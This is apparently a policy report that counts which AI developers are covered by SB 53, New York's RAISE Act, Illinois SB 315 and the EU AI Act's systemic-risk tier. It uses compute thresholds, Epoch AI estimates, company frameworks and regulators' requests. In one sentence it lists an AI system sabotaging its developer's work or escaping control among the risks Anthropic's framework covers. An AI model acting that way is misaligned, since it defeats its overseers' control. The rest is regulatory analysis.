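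If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Suppose a firm uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is only 5% of the original compute, so the firm does not become a provider. But if the original developer keeps its figure secret and the firm cannot make a reasonable estimate, the same work is three times the limit, and the firm becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model.

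A modifier's obligations also depend on the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers need to document only their own changes and new training data, which is true for ordinary general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, however, a firm that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule can also leave it unclear who, if anyone, owes the systemic-risk duties for a model just above the systemic-risk threshold. If a firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the modified model is over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25, because the European Commission counts the compute behind any existing parameters. But the modification is only 22% of the original compute, so the firm would not normally be the provider, and the original developer's own model stayed below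 the threshold. If the firm had added 4 × 10^24, or 44%, it would have owed the duties itself.

A firm can even become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU in its terms of use, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. A small European software company could therefore become responsible for a systemic-risk model it downloaded from another developer.

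All of this rests on guidelines that do not bind providers or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the act.

### Six invented developers

The table applies the three laws to six invented developers. Each offers its model in California, New York and the EU, except where the table mentions a model that stays in research. The startup's owner has $10 billion in yearly revenue. The fine-tuning firm adds 10^24 FLOP to an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The open-weight developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $5 billion a year.

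| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a 2 × 10^26 run and $50 million revenue | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Systemic-risk duties | Above every compute threshold but below $500 million; the EU has no revenue test |
| The same startup, wholly owned by a large company | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Systemic-risk duties | The owner's revenue counts in both states |
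| University with a 5 × 10^24 run | None | None | Ordinary duties at most; none if the model stays in research | Below 10^25 and 10^26 but above the EU's 10^23 marker |
| European firm with a 3 × 10^25 run | None | None | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Between the EU and state thresholds |
| Firm with $2 billion revenue that fine-tunes an open model | Probably none | Probably none | None as a model provider | Its own compute is 1% of 10^26 and 0.5% of the original's |
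| Open-weight developer above both the compute and revenue thresholds | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Systemic-risk duties | No open-source exemption applies at this level |

The independent startup's position is the clearest, with light duties in both states and the full set in the EU. It would struggle to rebut the EU's presumption because its model is at 20 times the threshold.

The second case is easy because it involves full ownership, but neither state defines "control", so a large company with a 40% stake and a veto over major decisions might or might not be an affiliate. It is also unclear when the heavier duties begin after a purchase. If the large company buys the startup in June, the startup has an affiliate that earned $10 billion in the preceding calendar year, which suggests that the duties begin at once. But a lawyer could argue that the revenue shouldn't count because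 the two companies were not affiliates when the owner earned it.

The university needs no exemption in either state because its model is far too small. In the EU, it has duties only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but doesn't explain when a university that posts a model alongside a research paper is acting commercially. The Commission did disregard several smaller models when it set the 10^23 marker, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. If the university does count as a provider, an open-source licence would reduce its duties to the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

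The European firm can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts that the level of the most advanced models will rise as AI improves, so the firm's case for a 3 × 10^25 model should get stronger each year. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The firm has to meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits for a decision. It can't rely on its safety measures to win the exemption, because the Commission considers them a way of managing systemic risk, not proof that the model poses none.

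The uncertainty over SB 53's wording matters most for the fine-tuning firm. On the more natural reading, the firm has no duties because its own compute is far below 10^26 FLOP. If a court also counted the original developer's compute, the firm would fall into the heavier tier because its revenue exceeds $500 million. On that reading, a startup that did the same fine-tuning would face only the lighter duties. The EU result is more certain, because the firm would have to use about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a third of the original model's compute.

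These laws all cover the developer of an open-weight model, but they leave some of its duties vague once other people have copies. SB 53 requires the developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models but doesn't specify whether those include copies that others have altered. The developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, and its framework must address security only for unreleased parameters, so publishing the parameters is not itself a breach. The European Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third limit will change the risk. This implies that the provider may have to anticipate smaller modifications, including attempts to remove the model's safeguards.

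## Counts from public estimates of training compute

These tests depend on how much compute each developer has used, which most of the leading companies don't publish. The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the training compute of well-known models. Its list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, has 33 entries from twelve developers. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws, and one of those estimates is close to a guess. The list stops in mid-2025, so a count for late 2026 requires some inference.

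### How outsiders estimate compute

When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its methods guide, *Estimation*, gives a rule of thumb for language models, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on, and then by six. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

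Another method estimates training compute from chip time and chip speed. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch assumed the chips ran at 30% of that speed and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the rated speed, so a wrong assumption can change the estimate by up to two-thirds. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

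For many closed models, neither method works because the developer hasn't published the model's size or the chips used to train it. Epoch then infers compute from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

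Epoch AI tested this method by withholding models with known compute and estimating their compute from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch shows individual results for five models below the threshold and one above it. The method wrongly put two of the five above the threshold and correctly placed the one that was above it. Both errors would make the count too high, but six models are far too few to establish a bias.

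The benchmark method also becomes less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute. A curve fitted to older models therefore overstates what newer ones used. Epoch declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also declined to apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computing while they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

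Epoch's guide gives each grade of estimate a 90% range: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the figures for chips and training time come from secondhand reports. Taken literally, this puts GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both the EU's threshold and California's. Hardly anyone is that unsure about GPT-4, and the list of 33 models grades the same estimate one step higher, as "low-precision". But the range is still a good reason not to rely on the second digit of these estimates.

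An estimate based on a model's parameters and training data mostly covers the main training run, while SB 53 and the EU's rules also count compute from later stages. A developer may therefore be over a threshold even if an outside estimate falls slightly below it.

### Twelve developers at the EU's threshold

Epoch AI looked for candidates for its list in recent releases from leading laboratories, at the top of benchmark leaderboards (including two that focus on Chinese models), and among the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It searched most thoroughly among companies known to have enough chips, and it counted variants of the same model as one. The 33 models break down by developer as follows.

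| Developer | Models on the list | Highest numerical estimate (FLOP) | Main basis of that estimate | Remains at 2.2 × 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Benchmark scores | Yes |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Benchmark scores and hardware | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Comparison with other models | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | Hardware and training time | Yes |
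| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training) | Parameters and data | Yes |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Benchmark scores | Yes |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | Parameters and data | Yes |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Mixed, partly benchmark scores | No |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | Parameters and data | No |
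| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | Parameters and data | No |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | Parameters and data | No |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) | The company's own figure | No |

The number of developers is more reliable than the number of models. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. Epoch included them because they perform better than earlier models or because their developers have the chips for a training run of that size. All eight come from OpenAI and Google, which each have other models on the list, so dropping them would leave 25 models but the same twelve developers.

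Epoch grades nine entries "high-precision", and they come from seven developers, none of which is OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Outsiders know the most about companies that publish their models' parameters or discuss their chips publicly.

The last column shows the effect of raising the threshold by a factor of 2.2, the average error of the benchmark method. Seven developers remain, and Mistral falls short by about 5%. This test is harsh and in one way unfair, because the error figure applies only to estimates from benchmark scores, and the estimates for the five developers that drop out rest mostly on other evidence. If only the benchmark-based estimates are divided by 2.2, all twelve developers stay above the original threshold.

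The count of twelve is fragile because several of the developers are very close to the threshold. Raising the threshold by a fifth would remove Aramco, Huawei and Inflection. Inflection may not belong in a legal count at all, because the EU's presumption applies only to models that exceed 10^25 and the company reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. Its other entry, Inflection-2.5, is included because Epoch assumed that it used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The company said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24.

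The count could also be too low. Epoch lists 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out. They include two video generators from Chinese companies, Kling and Seedance. If Kling is above the threshold, its developer, Kuaishou, would be the thirteenth on the list. Seedance would not change the count because its developer, ByteDance, is already included.

Developers counted in public compute estimates do not necessarily have duties in the EU. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, citing Epoch, and warned against treating such figures as counts of regulated models. Models offered only in China are outside the EU's rules. It is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models, and the duties may not apply to models that were on the market before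 August 2025. Counts of original training runs can also miss firms that become providers by modifying a large model.

The newest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, date from May 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, is missing. A later count could use Epoch's wider database, where major models generally appear within two weeks of release, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*. But a new entry doesn't need a compute figure, and Epoch says the database has one for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%). Many of the others are old or minor, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. Kumar and Manning add that a database of notable models misses more of the models well behind the frontier, and 10^25 falls further behind every year. Twelve is therefore probably now an undercount of the developers that have passed 10^25.

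Even so, the mid-2025 list weakens the supporters' premise that the few covered developers are already large, at least in the EU. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and Aramco are large, but Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu were startups when they trained these models, and the systemic-risk tier has no revenue test to exclude such companies.

### One firm name at 10^26

Far fewer models reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data estimated to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. So when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, no developer was publicly known to have trained a model that large.

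Epoch estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would still be above the threshold if the true figure were a quarter of that.

The other entry above 10^26 FLOP is Claude Opus 4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimated through a chain of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4 is larger again. Epoch concludes that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range extends both below and above the threshold, and Anthropic makes the list only because the central estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, is above it.

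In a 2025 FAQ, a supporter of SB 53 also counted two developers, but a different pair. The supporter wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and that both met the bill's revenue test, then $100 million. On Epoch's list, OpenAI's highest figure is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, well below the threshold.

The two sources date from about the same time, so newer models don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is GPT-4.5. Its estimate comes from benchmark scores, and if it is too low by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch may once have had a higher estimate for GPT-4.5. In April 2025, before Claude Opus 4 existed, Kumar and Manning used Epoch's data and counted two public models above 10^26. They don't name the models, but GPT-4.5 had come out in the same month as Grok-3.

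The supporter and Epoch both counted two developers but agreed on only one of them. The shared one was well supported, but each source's second was doubtful, so their agreement on the number does not confirm it. The plausible range in mid-2025 was wider than either source suggests. Raising the threshold by a factor of 2.2 would leave only xAI, while lowering it by the same factor, to about 4.5 × 10^25, would cover five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Several models without compute figures, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also have been above the threshold.

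Supporters can fairly say that every figure in that range is small, but they could not use public evidence to tell a particular company that the law did not cover it. The FAQ's wording, "publicly known", also matters because legal duties depend on what a company has done, whether or not outsiders know about it.

### Adding the revenue test in late 2026

The same count of developers now applies to laws in three states. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same 10^26 training-compute threshold as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which the other two laws do not. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*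 confirms that the revenue threshold is also the same, at $500 million including affiliates, and says most of the Illinois duties begin on January 1, 2028.

The Mondaq legal note uses "handful" for the models above 10^26, while the National Law Review note uses it for the developers that the Illinois law covers. Neither note lists them.

A list for late 2026 has to start from indirect evidence, because the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, have no public compute estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, a model more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This does not show that no larger model has been trained since, because developers have stopped disclosing enough information for outsiders to estimate compute.

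Computing capacity provides indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists the five developers that Epoch believes had the most capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A lower threshold would have covered the same five in mid-2025. Epoch says that it knows the American industry best and has not yet covered Chinese laboratories in the same way.

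For companies with this much hardware, 10^26 operations is no longer a large training run. Epoch estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the whole site trained one model at 40% of that speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about four days.

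Having the capacity for a training run above the threshold doesn't prove that a company has done one, because these companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports heavy spending on experiments and describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4. But Grok 4's training compute is five times the threshold, so a much smaller model can still exceed it. It would be surprising if any of the five companies had kept every run below 10^26 through late 2026. Meta is perhaps the least certain case, because the highest published estimate for one of its models is about half the threshold and Epoch considers its figures for Meta's capacity especially uncertain.

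All of them pass SB 53's revenue test, which for duties in 2026 is based on 2025 revenue. Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had billions in revenue in 2025. SpaceXAI passes because affiliates' revenue counts, and SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses alone bring in far more than the $500 million threshold.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers are covered. Mondaq explains that the state laws reach any developer, including those based abroad, whose models are accessible to users in the state. That would include open-weight models that anyone in California can download. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities and matches where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. But a strong model need not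 have used much compute, and the highest figure for any Chinese model on the 2025 list is 3.6 × 10^25. Its developer would have had to use nearly three times as much compute to pass 10^26. That is quite possible in two years, but no public estimate shows that it happened.

SB 53's revenue test counts gross revenue from every source, so ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei would meet it through advertising, online shopping and telephone equipment alone. The test could exempt only specialist companies, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, but that combined figure isn't enough to determine whether any one of the specialists earned $500 million.

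| Developer | Evidence of a run above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in 2025 | Heavier duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Public estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 | Yes, with affiliates | Firm |
| Anthropic | Speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4; very large capacity | Yes | Very likely |
| OpenAI | Very large capacity; GPT-4.5 within the margin of error | Yes | Very likely |
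| Google | Very large capacity | Yes | Very likely |
| Meta | Very large capacity; highest estimate about half the threshold | Yes | Likely |
| Microsoft, Nvidia | Enough chips, but no public estimate above 10^26 | Yes | Doubtful |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei | No public estimate above 10^26 | Yes, from all business | Doubtful |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public estimate above 10^26 | Unclear | Doubtful; perhaps the lighter duties only |

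A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore five to ten developers with the heavier duties, and five to thirteen with any duties under SB 53. The low end is much more likely than the high end, which would require every doubtful developer to have passed 10^26. If the three specialist companies met both the compute and revenue thresholds, all thirteen would have the heavier duties. SpaceXAI is the only developer that can be counted with confidence from published compute estimates alone. Companies' own compliance documents, where they exist, are better evidence than these estimates.

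At present, the number of covered developers is small almost entirely because of the compute test. The revenue test, which legislators added to protect startups, affects only the three companies in the last row, and only if they have passed 10^26. Its effect on them could soon change, because from January 2027 the test will use 2026 revenue, and an AI company's sales can multiply within a year.

Public estimates are worst at finding startups that are training their first frontier model, the kind of company that critics worry about most. Epoch searches released models, leaderboards and download counts. A startup that has raised a billion dollars and just begun its first run above 10^26 operations would have no product, benchmark score or database entry. SB 53 would cover it, but nobody outside the company could identify it as a covered developer.

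## Counts from company filings and regulators' actions

Developers know how much compute they have used, so what they publish and file under these laws can settle cases that outside estimates leave open. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework that they describe as meeting SB 53, which is much better evidence that they are subject to its heavier duties than any public estimate of their compute. New York has opened a register of large developers, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to register. The largest official number so far comes from the European Commission, which sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, though probably not all of them provide systemic-risk models.

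### Frameworks published for California

SB 53 does not create a register of large frontier developers. They have to post their frameworks on their own websites, so anyone who wants a count has to check each site. State releases are unlikely to name them, because the statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the annual incident reports that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated.

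Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), published on December 19, thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. Anthropic keeps this document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it has had since 2023. The separation helps in counting covered developers because a compliance framework, unlike a voluntary policy, shows that a company thinks a law applies to it.

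On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company states is its Frontier AI Framework under the California act. OpenAI has also kept its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it says does not depend on legal compute thresholds, unlike the new one. OpenAI's account of its duties should outweigh the rough outside estimates that put its models below California's threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, the supporter's count from 2025, named OpenAI as one of two covered developers and now looks right about the company, at least for 2026.

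OpenAI's statement does not identify which model made it a frontier developer. The framework applies to models covered by either California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, so the covered models OpenAI says it has "deployed externally" could be ones trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. SB 53 would also cover OpenAI if it had only begun training a model above 10^26. The May date does not prove that OpenAI spent five months without a framework, since an earlier document could have met the requirement.

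For other companies, the evidence is weaker. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine leading AI companies on safety using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none, and the index recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Frameworks count here regardless of quality. xAI's is included even though the reviewers gave the company a failing grade overall and the index describes its risk thresholds as effectively non-binding.

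These are the same five companies that Epoch AI believes have the most computing capacity, and their number matches the low end of the range of five to ten developers with the heavier duties under SB 53. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index does not grade Microsoft, Nvidia or Amazon, and its finding about frameworks does not separate legal compliance from voluntary publication. For instance, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the company's April framework as a more rigorous version of one it already had, and Meta could have made that update without a legal duty.

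A missing framework is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek may never have passed 10^26 operations, may have earned less than $500 million, or may be ignoring the law. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so low revenue can't explain its missing framework, but it is unclear whether Alibaba has trained a large enough model.

Companies publish safety policies voluntarily often enough to distort any count of covered developers based on those policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had joined them since. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers at the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 also has twelve names, but only six companies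 are on both lists (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia). The other six on METR's list are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. The other six on Epoch's include Mistral, ByteDance and Huawei.

Brookings thought SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Of these five, only Microsoft's inclusion is doubtful. Microsoft has published a safety policy, but so have companies that have probably never approached 10^26 operations.

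California may still have some say over who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., November 10, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the state's early implementation choices. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The statute already fixes the thresholds, so the choice is presumably about how the state interprets unclear terms and what it recommends to the legislature.

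### New York's register

New York opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Coverage of the launch named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register but gave no total. A total from November would have meant little because the deadline was still more than seven weeks away.

After the deadline, the register should be the best evidence of which companies owe the heavier duties in any of the three states, because each company will have classified itself, knowing its own compute and revenue, and will have had a reason to do so correctly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, and says the state may take action against companies that fail to register. A spokesperson would not explain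 how that would work. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Only large frontier developers have to register, so the register will leave out covered startups below the revenue threshold. The count will therefore be of little use to critics who worry most about those startups. It could also be slightly too high if a company that is unsure how to count its compute registers to be safe.

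National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording how they classified their models, what they assumed about compute, how much their affiliates earn, what connection they have to New York and which exceptions they rely on. Together, these memoranda would almost completely settle how many developers the thresholds cover, but companies have little reason to publish them.

Press summaries of the law are a poor basis for a count. The Paypers describes large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and leaves out the compute test. That description would cover thousands of companies that have never trained an AI model. Illinois has nothing to compare with New York's register yet, because the duties under its law have not begun.

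### Signatures and notifications in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant for providers of systemic-risk models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

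Whether a company signs the Code does not determine whether it falls in the systemic-risk tier. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the act. xAI said later that month that it would sign only the safety chapter. Both companies had models above 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimates, so a count of firms that signed the whole Code would have missed two of the clearest cases. It could also include firms with only small models, which may sign to reassure customers or regulators. xAI's partial signature is more informative than a full one, because a company that expected to stay out of the tier would have had little reason to sign the safety chapter alone.

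Besides signing the Code, OpenAI uses its own framework as the public summary of the safety and security framework it keeps under the Code. The company says this framework applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it is in effect describing itself as a provider in the EU's upper tier.

Official EU records would be better evidence than signatures. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Unlike outside compute estimates, the list should reflect providers' rebuttals and the Commission's designations. The number of notifications from providers would be closer to the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, including any that later lose the systemic-risk classification. Neither figure has been established, so a count for the EU still has to rest on weaker evidence.

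Even a complete set of notifications might leave out some large models for now, because models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have a transition period. Arab48 notes that you therefore can't tell which duties apply from the developer's name alone.

### The August 2026 information requests

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists at a daily briefing that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates the announcement to September 1 and reports that the requests covered copyright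 and the safety and security of models.

Accounts differ on what the figure of more than 30 companies covers. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Regnier as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", which makes the figure a total for both. According to Mondaq, the safety requests went to an unstated number of providers, and separate copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 applies the figure of 30 to safety and security alone.

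Regnier's statement is the closest to the source, so the safest reading is that more than 30 companies received requests on one subject or both. Regnier and Mondaq both describe the recipients as providers of general-purpose models, a group that includes providers of smaller models, who owe the copyright duties but not the safety duties. Arab48's version could suggest more than 30 systemic-risk providers, but that would be over twice as many developers as Epoch had found at 10^25 a year earlier. Epoch's list was probably incomplete, but it is unlikely to have missed that many.

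The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a dpa news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung on October 9. The report does not specify whether the Chinese companies had to answer questions about safety, copyright or both. Their inclusion shows that the Commission treats at least some Chinese developers as active in the EU market, but not that any of them is above 10^25. The requests are a preliminary step and don't establish that a company has broken the rules. A company could still dispute that it is a provider at all.

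The figure does help estimate how many companies fall under the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models. If the Commission found more than 30 companies to question, those duties must cover far more than a handful. If Mondaq is right, the true number is higher, because the figure would leave out every provider that had already published its summary or talked to the AI Office.

### The records side by side

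| Record | Date | Number or names | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks that companies identify as meeting SB 53 | December 2025 to May 2026 | At least two, from Anthropic and OpenAI | The company believes it owes the heavier duties |
| Fuller frameworks among the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute | Evidence to June 3, 2026 | Five | Publication, whether required or voluntary |
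| Frontier safety policies listed by METR | December 2025 | Twelve | Voluntary publication before SB 53 took effect |
| New York register | Opened November 10, 2026; deadline January 1, 2027 | No total at launch | Heavier duties only, once complete |
| Code of Practice signatories | Code published July 2025 | Arab48 names five; xAI chose the safety chapter only; Meta refused | Willingness to follow the Code |
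| EU notifications and the Article 52(6) list | Duties began August 2025 | Not established | Models above 10^25, and models in the systemic-risk tier |
| Commission information requests | August 29, 2026 | More than 30 companies | The Commission's interest in general-purpose providers at large |
| Epoch AI's compute estimates, for comparison | Mid-2025 | Twelve developers at 10^25; two at 10^26 | Likely compute, with wide margins of error |

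The company documents make the compute-based count for SB 53 more certain but add no developers to it. Based on their own statements, Anthropic and OpenAI can now be placed in the heavier tier as firmly as xAI. Google and Meta remain less certain because a general safety framework adds little to the evidence from their computing capacity. None of these records shows that Microsoft, Nvidia or any Chinese developer has passed 10^26 operations.

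A startup partway through its first training run above 10^26 operations could be missing from every public record. If it plans to sell in Europe, the European Commission might learn of the run before regulators in California or New York do, because the EU's duty to notify can arise before the model exists.

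## How cheaper computing and better algorithms shift coverage

The number of startups that begin a training run above 10^26 operations depends largely on its cost, which falls as chips improve. Cheaper computing therefore brings more developers under these laws, because a fixed number of operations fits within more budgets. Developers are also improving their algorithms, which lets them match an older model with fewer operations, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. People often call both trends "efficiency" and wrongly expect both to increase the number of developers covered.

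*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting money into operations and operations into performance. An investment i buys b = f_h(i) operations, which produce a model with performance p = f_a(b). Here f_h is price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. A compute threshold is set on b. When f_h improves, the same budget buys more operations, and some developers cross the threshold. An improvement in f_a raises p but doesn't change the number of operations a given budget buys.

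Heim and Koessler write that cheaper computing and better algorithms may both bring less wealthy developers within a given threshold. Cheaper computing can do this directly, but better algorithms do it only if developers spend the savings on larger runs or investors put in more money because computing has become more productive. Elsewhere in the paper, they distinguish the two more carefully. The EU AI Act names "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for the Commission to amend its threshold, and Heim and Koessler object that cheaper hardware changes who can afford a run but not what a model at the threshold can do.

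### The cost of 10^26 operations

Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in mid-2024, and a 10^25 run $7 million. They assume a developer can rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. They count only the final large run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

The $70 million figure is on the low side. At that rent, it buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to average about 7.1 × 10^14 operations per second. That is 72% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 36% with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 20 to 60% of peak as the realistic range, so $70 million is plausible only for 8-bit training. At 16 bits and 40% of peak, the same run costs about $126 million.

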